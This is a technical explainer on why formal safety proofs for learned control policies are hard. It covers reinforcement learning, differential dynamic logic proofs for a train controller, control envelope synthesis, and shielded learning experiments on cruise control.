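# Why formal safety guarantees for learned control policies are hard

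## Learned policies, models and what a safety proof says

A control policy is a rule that picks an action for a machine from the machine's current state. A simple thermostat policy turns the heat on below 19 degrees and off otherwise. The neural network that steers a driverless car is also a control policy. A formal safety guarantee for a policy is a mathematical proof that the machine never enters a dangerous state while the policy controls it. Engineers can often produce such proofs for simple, hand-written controllers. The proofs are much harder to produce for learned policies, which come from training and are usually neural networks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), describes learned policies as highly capable but hard to interpret, unreliable in situations unlike their training, and vulnerable to inputs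 crafted to fool them.

### How reward produces a policy

Most of the policies in this report come from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), define a learning problem by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition mapping that gives the next state for each state and action, and a reward function that gives a number for each state and action. The task is to find a policy that at least approximately maximizes reward over time.

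For example, a training task in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) rewards a train for stopping at a station. The train starts 1,000 metres away. It earns 10 points if it enters the target range at less than 1 metre per second, loses 10 if it runs past the station, and loses 0.05 per step to discourage delay. A run lasts at most 100 control cycles, where a control cycle is the interval between one decision and the next.

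Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, is one of the oldest ways to turn such numbers into a policy. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total reward to expect after taking a in s and acting well from then on. After each step the learner corrects one entry. In slightly simplified notation, the rule that Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, uses is:

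Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ R + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, η is a step size, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The bracketed term is the difference between the learner's latest observation and the table's prediction. In each state, the finished policy takes the action with the largest entry. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead.

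The rule contains no equation of motion. The learner needs only to observe what happened, which is why reinforcement learning works on machines that nobody can model well. The rule also contains no safety property, a condition that must hold at every moment. Running past the station only lowers the score. In the train task, stopping in range is worth 20 points more than overshooting, so a policy that overshoots once in 1,000 runs loses an average of 0.02 points per run. If braking later saves one control cycle per run, worth a flat 0.05 points, that policy scores higher than one that never overshoots. A larger penalty moves the break-even point, but the learner still trades safety against speed.

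### Why testing says little about rare failures

The obvious remedy is to test the trained policy. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how much testing driverless cars would need. If a car has probability R of completing any given mile without failure, then n miles without a failure support that value of R at confidence level C, where C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

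That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. A safer car would have to drive even farther for an equally precise estimate.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. This is strong evidence about fairly common events, but Waymo still publishes no comparison for deaths alone, because the mileage is too small for a statistically significant result.

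The Waymo figures also pool many versions of the software, and splitting them by version would weaken the statistics. This matters for learned policies because retraining changes them. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that under a purely statistical approach, even a slight modification requires complete recertification. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where people assumed that a safe design would still be safe after it was changed.

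A computer can simulate enough runs to test for rare failures. By the same formula, about 3 million simulated runs without an overshoot would show, with 95% confidence, that a train policy overshoots less than once in a million simulated runs. But this result carries over to the real train only if the simulator's equations describe it well enough. Someone who already trusts those equations can try to prove something about every run instead of sampling a few million.

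### Programs that include the physics

Such a proof must describe the controller and the machine in one language. Hybrid programs are a small programming language for this purpose, combining the discrete steps of software with continuous motion. Six constructions are enough for what follows.

| Notation | Effect | In a train model |
|---|---|---|
| x := θ | sets x to the value of θ | a := −B applies the brakes |
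| ?F | continues if F is true, otherwise abandons the run | a check before accelerating |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β and leaves open which | accelerate or brake |
| α; β | runs α, then β | first the controller, then the motion |
| α* | repeats α any number of times, including zero | one control cycle after another |
| {x′ = θ & F} | lets x change along the differential equation for some length of time, while F stays true | position and speed change |

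Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is the logic for stating and proving what hybrid programs can and cannot do. Its central formula is [α]P, which means that P is true in every state that program α can reach. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks dL proofs, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reports that it also provides a substantial amount of automation.

Safety claims about controlled machines nearly always take one form:

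init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

Here ctrl is the controller and plant is the physical system, which the model describes by differential equations. The formula means that if the machine starts in a state where init is true, safe is true after any number of control cycles, whichever permitted actions the controller picks. The motion may stop after any length of time the model permits, so the states the program can reach include those in the middle of a control cycle as well as those at its end.

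The formula covers only the runs that the program does not abandon. If every test in the controller fails, no run gets past the controller, so nothing unsafe can happen in the model and the formula is true only because it has no runs left to cover. A real train with no permitted action, however, keeps rolling. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023), a method that constructs safe controllers automatically, therefore adds a separate requirement that at least one action is always available.

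### The train

Kabra and colleagues illustrate their method with a train, in a model that they adapt from an earlier case study of the European Train Control System. The train has position p and speed v. It may travel as far as a point e, up to which the network's scheduler has cleared the track. Beyond e there may be obstacles or other trains. The controller has two actions, accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B, and it chooses again after at most T seconds. With a placeholder for the one condition that takes some work to find, the model is:

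```
init:   A > 0, B > 0, T > 0, v ≥ 0, e − p > v²/(2B)
ctrl:   (?safeAccel; a := A)  ∪  (a := −B)
plant:  t := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T, v ≥ 0}
safe:   e − p > 0
```

The last condition in init excludes states from which no controller could stop the train before e. At braking rate B, the train takes v/B seconds to stop and averages v/2 over that time, so it travels v²/(2B) metres, and e must be further away than that. The clock t restarts in every cycle, and the condition t ≤ T ensures that the software regains control within time T. The condition v ≥ 0 prevents braking from driving the train backwards. The placeholder safeAccel is an action guard, a condition on the state under which the controller may accelerate.

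Suppose the train starts at p = 0 with v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), and that e = 1,000 m, A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 2 s. Its braking distance is 20²/2 = 200 m. If the controller accelerates for one full cycle, the train moves 41 m and reaches 21 m/s. If it brakes instead, the train moves 38 m and slows to 18 m/s. The proof uses variables instead of these numbers, so it covers every train whose values satisfy init.

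Everything in the formula is conditional on the model. If wet leaves on the rails cut the real braking rate to 0.8 m/s², the train needs 250 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it starts to brake 210 m before e, which is safe in the model, it stops 40 m past e. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a higher braking rate than the train can achieve on those rails.

Fulton and Platzer require the environment to be accurately modelled, which means that after every action the controller may take, the state that actually follows is one that the plant's equations allow. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues list what this requires in practice. The system must have values for the relevant quantities, such as p, v and e, at least within some error bound. The designer must know which actions the machine and everyone else around it might take. The equations of motion must also predict the effects of those actions well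 enough. One train on a single track is about as favourable a case as one could find, but even there the slope of the line can make the equations inaccurate. The 2025 training task includes an incline that adds an unknown term to the train's acceleration.

### Two lists of drawbacks

In the slides for their 2018 paper, Fulton and Platzer compare the benefits and drawbacks of model-based verification and reinforcement learning. Each approach is weak roughly where the other is strong.

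Model-based verification offers strong guarantees and automated analysis. Its first drawback is that the policies it yields are typically nondeterministic. They specify which actions are safe, but not which are useful. In the train example, a controller that brakes in every cycle stops the train permanently after 200 m, 800 m short of e, and the safety proof covers this controller as fully as a good one. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a similar case, in which constant braking would be safe but a network can learn to balance braking against other aims, such as not falling behind.

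The other drawback of verification is that it needs an accurate model. Fulton and Platzer say in their slides that accurate, analyzable models often exist but perfect ones don't. In their paper, they explain that high-fidelity models of physical systems are expensive to develop and often intractable to verify, so the model in a proof tends to be simplified.

Reinforcement learning finds effective policies without needing a complete model, but it lacks strong safety guarantees. They are missing both for the finished policy and during training, when the learner tries actions whose effects are not yet known.

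They also list, still under reinforcement learning, that people obtain and check its proofs by hand, and that formal proofs mean "decades-long proof development". This is the entry most likely to end up on the wrong side, since proofs are the business of verification. The slides do not elaborate, but the remark fits the theory of learning algorithms, where the typical theorem is that an algorithm converges to the best policy. Zhang describes such proofs as delicate and cites a peer-reviewed paper with a major result that its own erratum shows to be entirely wrong. The first convergence proofs for Q-learning date from around 1990. Zhang's machine-checked proof, for the form of the algorithm now in common use, came in November 2025. It took three months of part-time work, with help from language models and no previous experience of the proof checker, so "decades" is out of date as an estimate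 of the effort. (Verification is laborious too: Kabra and colleagues observe that most initial designs need repairs before a proof goes through.)

Even a perfect convergence proof would not resolve the first item on that list. Zhang's theorem covers tables with finitely many states and actions, not neural networks, and it establishes that the table entries approach the best achievable values for the given reward. If an occasional overshoot saves enough time to increase the total reward, the algorithm converges to a policy that occasionally overshoots.

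Fulton and Platzer call their goal "provably correct reinforcement learning". They start from a proof that covers a whole set of actions in a world described by a few equations. The learned policy picks one action at a time, for a machine that those equations only approximate. Extending the proof to the policy requires giving something up, which may be some of the policy's freedom to act, some of the conditions under which the guarantee holds, or a great deal of time.

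## How a safety proof yields a set of allowed actions

The train model does not yet define safeAccel, the condition under which the controller may accelerate. Defining it produces a control envelope, a controller that deliberately allows every action the proof covers in each state instead of picking one. Deriving the condition takes only school-level mechanics and supplies most of the safety proof.

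From here on, the train has a stronger engine (A = 1 m/s²) and stronger brakes (B = 2 m/s²). Its controller decides at least once a second, so T = 1 s. Its speed is again 20 m/s.

### The train's envelope

Full braking from speed v covers v²/(2B) metres, which is now 100 m. A train with more than 100 m left can brake until it stops and never reach e, without making any further decision. It helps to give the spare distance a name:

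margin = (e − p) − v²/(2B)

The margin is how far short of e the train would stop if it braked fully from now on. Braking forever is safe whenever the margin is positive.

Accelerating takes more room, because the controller may not get another chance to act for T seconds. In that time the train travels vT + AT²/2 metres and reaches speed v + AT, and from that speed it still has to be able to stop. So the controller may accelerate if

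e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 20 + 0.5 + 21²/4 = 130.75 m. A full cycle is the worst case, because if the controller regains control earlier, the train has travelled less far and is moving more slowly.

At 20 m/s, the envelope contains both actions when more than 130.75 m remain. Between 100 and 130.75 m, it contains only braking. At 100 m or less, the train is outside the states the proof covers, so the proof guarantees nothing.

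The same calculation works for any constant acceleration a between −B and A. One full cycle reduces the margin by (1 + a/B)(vT + aT²/2) if the train doesn't stop during the cycle.

| Action for one second at 20 m/s | Margin used up | Distance left must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking (−2 m/s²) | 0 m | 100 m |
| Gentle braking (−1 m/s²) | 9.75 m | 109.75 m |
| Coasting (0 m/s²) | 20 m | 120 m |
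| Full acceleration (1 m/s²) | 30.75 m | 130.75 m |

With 125 m left, coasting for a second would be safe, but the two-action model requires the train to brake hard because it doesn't include coasting. An envelope is permissive if it allows many actions in many states, and conservative if it allows few. How permissive it can be depends on which actions the designer included. The running example in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* includes more actions. It always permits full braking and has separate guards for zero acceleration and for other values.

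The train's guard comes from Platzer and Quesel's *European Train Control System* (2009). They started with a model taken from the system's official specification, which does not set the distance at which a train must start to brake. The model was unsafe until they worked out the missing constraint. Their formula for the braking point gives the same 130.75 m for this train. Their controller may choose any acceleration between −B and A beyond that distance but must brake fully within it, so it also rules out coasting at 125 m.

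### The invariant proof

The safety formula covers any number of control cycles, so nobody can check them one at a time. The proof instead uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies the safety property, and is still true after a control cycle if it was true before. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes how the loop rule of dL splits a proof into these three cases.

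The safety property itself, e − p > 0, is too weak to serve as the invariant. A train moving at 20 m/s with 1 m to go satisfies it, but will pass e about a twentieth of a second later whichever action the controller picks. The invariant must also exclude states that are still safe but from which no action can prevent a violation, and requiring a positive margin does this.

Two of the three cases are then easy to prove. The margin is positive at the start because init contains that condition. A positive margin implies e − p > 0 because a braking distance is never negative.

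That leaves the control cycle, where the proof treats braking and accelerating separately. If the train brakes for t seconds, the distance left and the braking distance both shrink by vt − Bt²/2, so the margin stays the same. If it accelerates, the margin shrinks throughout the cycle, but the guard allows acceleration only if the margin will still be positive after T seconds. The margin is therefore positive at every earlier moment too.

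The KeYmaera X prover follows the same split and replaces the differential equations with their solutions. This leaves inequalities between real numbers, and quantifier elimination decides whether they hold.

In a short example of the invariant, the train starts 150 m before e at 20 m/s, and the controller makes one decision a second. The margin is 50 m. After one second of acceleration, 129.5 m remain, the speed is 21 m/s and the margin is 19.25 m. Another second of acceleration would use 32.25 m of margin, so the controller must brake. After five braking cycles, the train is moving at 11 m/s with 49.5 m left. The margin is still 19.25 m, but at this lower speed a second of acceleration would use only 17.25 m of it, so the envelope allows acceleration again.

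Platzer and Quesel's proof has an extra branch because, in their model, the network's scheduler can move e while the train is running, so the scheduler's messages must also preserve the invariant. If e is a point where trains must stop, the scheduler may move it further away but never closer. This rule works even when the scheduler doesn't know exactly where the train is. Platzer and Quesel also show that trains can't collide if each one respects its own limit and the scheduler never clears the same stretch of track for two of them. This result connects the proof about one train and one point to the safety of a whole network.

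### Why verifiers leave the choice open

Verifying a controller that doesn't decide what to do is useful because the safety formula applies to every run of the program. Suppose a neural network controls the train and always picks an action inside the envelope. Each run of the train under the network is also a run of the envelope, so the proof covers it without anyone having to examine the network's weights.

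This helps with the retraining problem from the previous section. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) treats each decision of the control software as an untrusted suggestion. A monitor checks whether the suggestion is among the actions known to be safe, and if it isn't, the robot brakes. Only the monitor's condition and the fallback have to be correct, so developers can change the control software as often as they like.

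The same holds for changes unrelated to learning. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues note in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) that a nondeterministic model of a robot represents a family of controllers, so switching to a better sensor or a faster algorithm does not necessarily require a new proof.

Kabra and colleagues argue that envelopes also help verify industrial controllers that are too complex to verify directly, because the model needs only the parts that matter for safety. For example, a train controller may account for the timetable, energy use and passenger comfort, but the model leaves these out.

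Platzer and Quesel test the idea on a proportional-integral controller, a standard design that sets the acceleration from the current speed error and the sum of past errors. Its equations are harder to handle than the simple train's and have no convenient polynomial solutions. They prove that whatever this controller does, their simple model with a free choice of acceleration can put the train in the same place at the same time. They then prove that the controller is safe when combined with the automatic braking rule.

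### Safe, live and optimal

The safety proof can't rank the allowed actions. Its formula is about all runs and contains no objective, such as arrival time or energy use, so one can't derive from it that one allowed action is better than another. For the same reason, the proof is highly reusable and covers even the train that brakes in every cycle. Fulton and Platzer write that finding the best of the allowed actions takes "significant extra effort".

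A verifier can also prove liveness, the property that the machine reaches its goal. In dL, liveness statements typically use the diamond modality ⟨α⟩P, which means that at least one run of α reaches a state where P is true. Platzer and Quesel prove for their trains that, for every position on the track, some run reaches it. This holds only if the scheduler keeps extending the cleared track because the trains ahead move on. Liveness often depends on this kind of cooperation from others. Bohrer and colleagues call liveness challenging even to state for robots that avoid obstacles. They instead verify it for waypoint following, where it means that the robot can always drive the rest of the way. They could reuse much of their safety proof in the liveness proof.

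These theorems are useful because they show that the envelope isn't so strict that the machine gets stuck. But they carry over to individual controllers much less well than safety does. A controller inside the envelope is safe if every run of the envelope is safe. But even if some run of the envelope reaches the station, a particular controller inside it may never produce that run, as with the train that always brakes.

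Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Constructive Hybrid Games*, make a related point about a car that should stop exactly at a goal. Taken separately, a safety theorem and a liveness theorem can both have trivial solutions. Staying at the start is safe, and accelerating all the way is live because the car reaches the goal before overshooting it. A reach-avoid specification rules out these solutions by requiring one strategy that is both safe and live. Their proof sets lower and upper limits on the car's speed at each position, so that it neither stops short of the goal nor overshoots it.

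Unlike a safety proof, a reach-avoid proof must also assume that control cycles have a minimum length. If the first cycle lasts half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, infinitely many cycles fit into one second and the car never reaches its goal. Bohrer and Platzer therefore require each cycle to last at least T/2.

Even a reach-avoid proof doesn't establish that a policy is optimal, because a policy that gets a car to its destination late can still meet the specification. To prove optimality, a verifier would have to add an objective to the model and show that no other safe policy scores higher on it. A new timetable or a different electricity price could change the objective and invalidate that proof, but the safety proof for the envelope would still hold.

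### Finding the most permissive envelope

The same train can have many correct envelopes. One that allows acceleration only when more than 500 m remain is safe at 20 m/s, but it also forbids acceleration on a long stretch of track where accelerating would be safe. CESAR, the method the train model comes from, searches for the most permissive envelope. Kabra and colleagues rank envelopes first by the set of states in which each guarantees safety, where larger is better, and then by how many actions each allows in those states. They call the highest-ranked envelope "optimal", a term that refers to this ranking and not to the fastest or cheapest way to drive.

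They define this winner with a game between two players. One player stands for the controller and chooses between accelerating and braking in each cycle. The other stands for the environment and chooses how long each cycle lasts, up to T, and how many cycles there are. The environment wins if the train reaches e. For the train, the formula is

[((a := A ∩ a := −B); plant)*] safe

where the symbol ∩ marks a choice that belongs to the controller. The formula is true in exactly those states from which the controller can win however the environment plays.

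These states form the largest controllable invariant. A controllable invariant is a set of safe states where every state has at least one action that keeps the machine in the set for a whole cycle. The action guards follow mechanically from such a set. The controller may take any action that is certain to keep the machine in the set for one cycle. For the train, the set consists of the states with a positive margin, and the guard for accelerating is the 130.75 m condition derived above.

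Writing the answer as a game is not yet practical, because a train can't solve a game with arbitrarily many rounds each time it accelerates. It needs an explicit inequality. CESAR gets one by simplifying the game without making it any easier for the controller. If the controller can win the simplified game from some state, it can also win the original game from that state, so the resulting inequality is safe even if it excludes some safe states.

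In the simplest version, the controller chooses one fallback action and keeps to it forever. Braking in repeated cycles has the same effect as braking continuously, so the loop can be removed and algebra gives the stopping distance, v²/(2B). For the train, this restriction excludes no safe states.

It does lose something for a robot in a corridor, another of Kabra and colleagues' examples. On the plan, one corridor runs right from a junction, another runs down, and a short dead end lies to the left. The robot moves at constant speed V, can go only left or down, and can't stop. In the right-hand corridor, neither action is safe forever. Going down means hitting the wall, and going left means passing the junction and crashing at the dead end. The robot has to go left and then turn down at the junction.

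CESAR handles this by letting the fallback switch between actions a limited number of times. The controller plans a switch for a given moment, but the environment determines when the next cycle begins, so the switch may come up to T seconds late, and the plan has to work throughout that interval. If the corridors are 2R wide and the robot moves at speed V, it is sure to get a decision inside the junction only if VT < 2R. With corridors 2 m wide and one decision a second, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s can always make the turn, so the corridor on the right becomes part of the invariant. At 2.5 m/s, it might cross the whole junction between two decisions, so the guarantee covers only the downward corridor and the junction. Allowing a second switch adds no further states in this example. A power station that can't dispense more power than it has produced does need two switches, because it produces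 power, dispenses it to meet a quota, and then goes back to charging.

To establish that the invariant includes every state from which the train can be kept safe, the proof has to show that the environment can win from every state outside it. Full braking keeps the margin constant and every other action reduces it while the train is moving, so a margin that is zero or negative can't become positive again. With 95 m left at 20 m/s, a train that brakes as hard as it can still passes e at about 4.5 m/s and stops 5 m beyond. The 100 m limit therefore follows from the modelled train's braking ability and applies to any controller.

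Kabra and colleagues turn this kind of argument into a general method. They compare two copies of a system, one restricted to a single action and one free to choose, and prove that the restricted copy never does worse on some measure of safety. They then only need to show that the single action fails outside the invariant. CESAR finds the most permissive envelope in six of their eight test problems. The other two have equations of motion that can't be solved exactly, so CESAR has to approximate. KeYmaera X confirmed that all eight envelopes are safe.

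Limiting the number of switches also rules out some safe strategies. Kabra and colleagues mention a car that must keep a constant speed on a circular track. It can stay on the track indefinitely only by steering again and again, so no plan with finitely many switches can keep it there.

### Envelopes for reaching a goal

CESAR works only on a fixed template in which a controller and a plant take turns in a loop. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction and extends the approach beyond safety. Its method accepts any hybrid game, meaning a hybrid program in which each choice belongs to one of two players. Such a game can express safety, liveness or both, and it can include an opponent, such as a car ahead that brakes without warning.

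The method centers on the subvalue map, which attaches a formula to every part of the program. Each formula describes states from which the controller can still win the rest of the game. At each decision, the controller may choose any option whose formula is currently true. For the train, the formula at the choice between accelerating and braking requires a positive margin, and the formula on the accelerating branch is the 130.75 m condition.

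A map can be correct in all these respects and still be useless. For example, a map for the train could have the correct guard for accelerating but never permit braking. With 120 m left at 20 m/s, the controller could save the train only by braking, which the map forbids. Kabra and colleagues therefore require what they call an inductive subvalue map, which always allows at least one action and guarantees that the controller can win by following it.

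Loops need special care when the aim is to reach a goal. The controller may repeat a loop any number of times, provided it can always still finish in finitely many rounds. In a version of the train problem where the controller chooses when to intervene, it also had to be prevented from "winning" by intervening so often that time stops advancing.

They prove that a most permissive map exists for every game. As with CESAR, the exact version is impractical at run time, so their algorithm uses only polynomial inequalities, which a computer can check quickly. It solved five new problems that CESAR could not, including a track that requires infinitely many changes of direction. On 25 problems in which a quadcopter must reach a target area without hitting obstacles, it found envelopes for 17 and ran out of time on the other eight. NYCS, a tool with optimizations for such problems, solved all 25,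 but it needs concrete numbers for the parameters, whereas the new method gives formulas that hold for any values.

An envelope can allow policies that are safe but perform badly, and making it more permissive doesn't rule them out, because that only adds actions. In one of the five new problems, a surgical robot scales down the surgeon's force to keep a tool within set boundaries. The scaling factor can be any number from zero upwards, and zero is always safe because the tool then doesn't move. Even an envelope for reaching a goal sets no deadline unless someone writes one into the game. Kabra and colleagues say in a footnote that they compute maximal sets of actions and have no step for identifying the best one.

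In the train example, the safety proof leaves many choices open. Suppose the train is 1,000 m before e, travelling at 20 m/s, with one decision a second. For the first ten seconds, the most permissive envelope allows both braking and accelerating at every decision, which makes 1,024 possible sequences. If the train always brakes, it ends up standing still 900 m before e. If it always accelerates, it reaches 30 m/s with 750 m to go. All the sequences satisfy the safety formula, so choosing between them requires a reward or some other objective from outside the proof.

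## Learning the useful action inside the allowed set

Given such a reward, reinforcement learning can search for a policy that scores well. If the train only carries out actions from the envelope, the safety proof covers the whole search, including the early stage when the learner acts almost at random. A component called a shield restricts the train to those actions.

### How a shield works

A shield consists of a test and a fallback. The test is the controller monitor, a function CM(s, a) that is true when the envelope allows action a in state s. For the train, which can brake or accelerate, the monitor always accepts braking and accepts accelerating if the envelope's guard is true.

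At run time, the train's computer inserts the current position and speed into the monitor and compares two numbers. The monitor needs no differential equation or loop because the proof already covers both. KeYmaera X can generate such monitors from a verified model, along with a proof that they are correct. The full monitor also compares the stored values before and after the controller runs, so it rejects a controller that picks a permitted acceleration but overwrites p or v.

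If the train is moving at 20 m/s with 125 m left and the learner picks acceleration, the monitor rejects the action because the guard requires more than 130.75 m, and the train brakes fully instead. With 140 m left, the monitor would allow the acceleration. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* builds its shield as a wrapper around the environment, so the learner trains in the wrapped environment as it would in any other. The wrapper can protect any learning algorithm, or a controller that doesn't learn. In the experiments, shielding added at most 15% to training time.

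*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) distinguishes pre-shields from post-shields. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from, so the learning algorithm must be able to handle such a list. A post-shield lets the learner choose any action and replaces it if it isn't permitted. This works with any algorithm but can distort what the learner learns.

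In Q-learning, for example, suppose the learner chooses to accelerate with 125 m left and the post-shield brakes instead. If the learner then updates its table entry for accelerating, it credits acceleration with the result of braking. After enough such updates, both actions have the same value in the table, even though accelerating in that state would send the train past e.

Pranger and Könighofer's shields use models with finitely many states and known probabilities. For each action, their tool computes the lowest achievable risk of an accident after taking it, and the shield allows the action if that risk is within a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones. A dL proof covers every run of the model, however unlikely, so it has no risk threshold.

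### Justified Speculative Control

Fulton and Platzer call their 2018 method Justified Speculative Control. It works like a pre-shield, with an extra rule for when the model turns out to be wrong. The rule relies on a second test, the model monitor MM(s, a, s′), which checks whether the change from state s to state s′ after action a fits the model's equations. In outline, the algorithm is:

```
1  previous := start;  current := start;  last := do nothing
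2  while the run is not over:
3      if MM(previous, last, current):
4          action := learner's pick among all a with CM(current, a)
5      else:
6          action := learner's pick among all actions
7      previous := current;  last := action
8      current := the state that follows
9      update the learner with previous, action, current
```

Line 1 makes the first check succeed automatically because nothing has happened yet, so the learner starts out restricted to the envelope. In every later cycle, line 3 compares the previous cycle with the model's prediction. If the train braked for one second from 20 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 18 m/s after 19 m. If the sensors measure 19 m/s instead, the brakes are weaker than in the model and the check fails.

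Line 4 is the shield, and line 6 removes it. Lines 7 to 9 record what happened and pass it to the learner, which may be a table or a neural network. (The published listing never updates the stored last action, but the formal definition that follows it uses the correct one.)

The algorithm therefore allows action a in cycle i if

CM(sᵢ, a) or not MM(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The guard follows from the equations, so when they fail, its proof no longer applies and the restriction is lifted. In their slides, Fulton and Platzer give the example of an obstacle missing from the model, where an action that is safe in the model ends in a crash. The learner is then "justified" in speculating, meaning that it may try unverified actions.

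Their main theorem shows that if the model is accurate and the safety formula has a proof, every state the learner visits is safe.

The argument reuses the invariant from the original proof. The start state satisfies it. Suppose the invariant holds at the beginning of some cycle. The controller monitor has accepted the action, so the controller in the model could have chosen it. The model is accurate, so its equations allow the motion that follows. The original proof therefore covers this cycle, and the invariant still holds when the cycle ends. By induction, the invariant holds after every cycle, and it implies the safety property.

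This argument does not depend on the reward, the learner's table or the amount of training, so the theorem holds from the first step of training and for any learning algorithm. For the same reason, the theorem gives no information about how well the policy drives.

The controller monitor must always accept at least one action, or the learning process in the theorem stops.

Generated monitors can also be overcautious. An overcautious controller monitor only shrinks the set of allowed actions. But a false alarm from the model monitor lifts the restriction on the learner even though the proof still applies, and the learner may then pick an unsafe action. The theorem therefore requires a model monitor that accepts every change of state the model allows.

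The theorem extends to the finished policy only if the policy comes with a fallback that is known to be safe. The policy may need one because its Q-table can favor an action that the shield blocked during training. With 125 m left, for example, the shield always blocks acceleration, so the entry for accelerating keeps its initial value, often zero. If penalties for delay have pushed the entry for braking below that value, accelerating has the largest entry, and an unshielded train that follows the table will accelerate.

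### The cruise-control experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another and must not hit it. Their model tracks the gap between the cars and how fast it changes. In each cycle, the follower can accelerate away from the lead car (in relative terms), accelerate towards it, or hold the gap steady if the relative speed is already zero. The envelope always permits accelerating away, but permits accelerating towards the lead car only if the follower could still stop closing the gap in time after a full cycle. This condition is much like the train's guard.

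The learner used Q-learning on a discretized version of the problem. Fulton and Platzer trained it with and without the shield, then ran each finished policy from 12,848 starting states. They left out states from which even full braking would end in a crash. A run counted as "steady" if the follower neither crashed nor lost the lead car.

| Simulator | Training steps | Shielded: crashed | Shielded: fell behind | Shielded: steady | Plain: crashed | Plain: fell behind | Plain: steady |
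|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| Matches the model | 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| Matches the model | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% errors | 1,000 | 3 | 12,539 | 306 | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
| 5% errors | 10,000 | 7 | 12,502 | 339 | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| 5% errors | 100,000 | 5 | 12,359 | 484 | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

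When the simulator matched the model, the shielded policy never crashed, as the theorem predicts. Plain Q-learning crashed from 82% of the starting states even after 100,000 steps.

In the paper's table, after 100,000 steps, the shielded policy fell behind from 12,375 starting states and the plain one from 2,284. This contradicts the paper's text, which says that the shielded learner had "significantly fewer fall-behind states".

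The shielded policy drove steadily from 473 starting states, compared with 72 without the shield, but it also avoided crashing from many more states. Where the shield prevented a crash, the policy mostly fell behind instead of driving steadily. Among the starting states that didn't lead to a crash, 3.7% led to steady driving with the shield and 3.1% without it.

A policy can act safely from every starting state and still fail at its task from 96% of them. The shield isn't the only cause, since the plain learner did even worse with every action available. A hundred times as much training only raised the shielded policy's steady count from 289 to 473. Fulton and Platzer chose Q-learning for its simplicity and left more effective algorithms to future work.

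In the second experiment, the simulator shifted the relative position of the cars by −2 units with 5% probability. The model doesn't allow for these shifts, so the theorem no longer applies. The shielded policies crashed from at most seven starting states, and Fulton and Platzer attribute all of these crashes to the injected errors. The result is encouraging but not very surprising, because a car that usually hangs back has room to absorb a small error.

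The third experiment tested a way to guide the learner after the model fails. The original method lets the learner speculate in pursuit of its usual reward, while the variant rewards it for getting closer to states that the model describes. With 5% errors, the original crashed from 3 starting states and the variant from 2. The counts were 18 and 16 with 25% errors, and 41 and 34 with 50% errors.

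The variant did better each time, but chance alone could easily produce gaps this small between single runs. Fulton and colleagues later wrote that the idea seems to work well when errors are small and intermittent, but called it "not a particularly principled approach".

### What shields do to the reward

A shield only removes actions, so a shielded policy can't outperform the best unshielded one. But learners rarely find the best policy, and a shield can help them find a better one than they otherwise would, because they don't have to discover every dangerous action by trial and error.

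Pranger and Könighofer measured this effect on small grids. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a patrolling opponent. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. Without the shield, its reward stayed low and the opponent caught it repeatedly throughout training.

In another task, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but never stopped slipping into the lava. The shielded agents earned a high reward early on. Their shields allowed a small risk, so they still slipped into the lava, but only a few times. Conditions were nearly ideal for shielding, because the software generated the shield's model from the grid itself.

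*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar benefit for offline learning, where the learner works from a fixed set of recorded data. The shielded methods needed less data than the unshielded ones to reach the same performance. With plenty of data, the two performed about equally well, so in these tests the shield did not prevent the learner from finding near-optimal policies.

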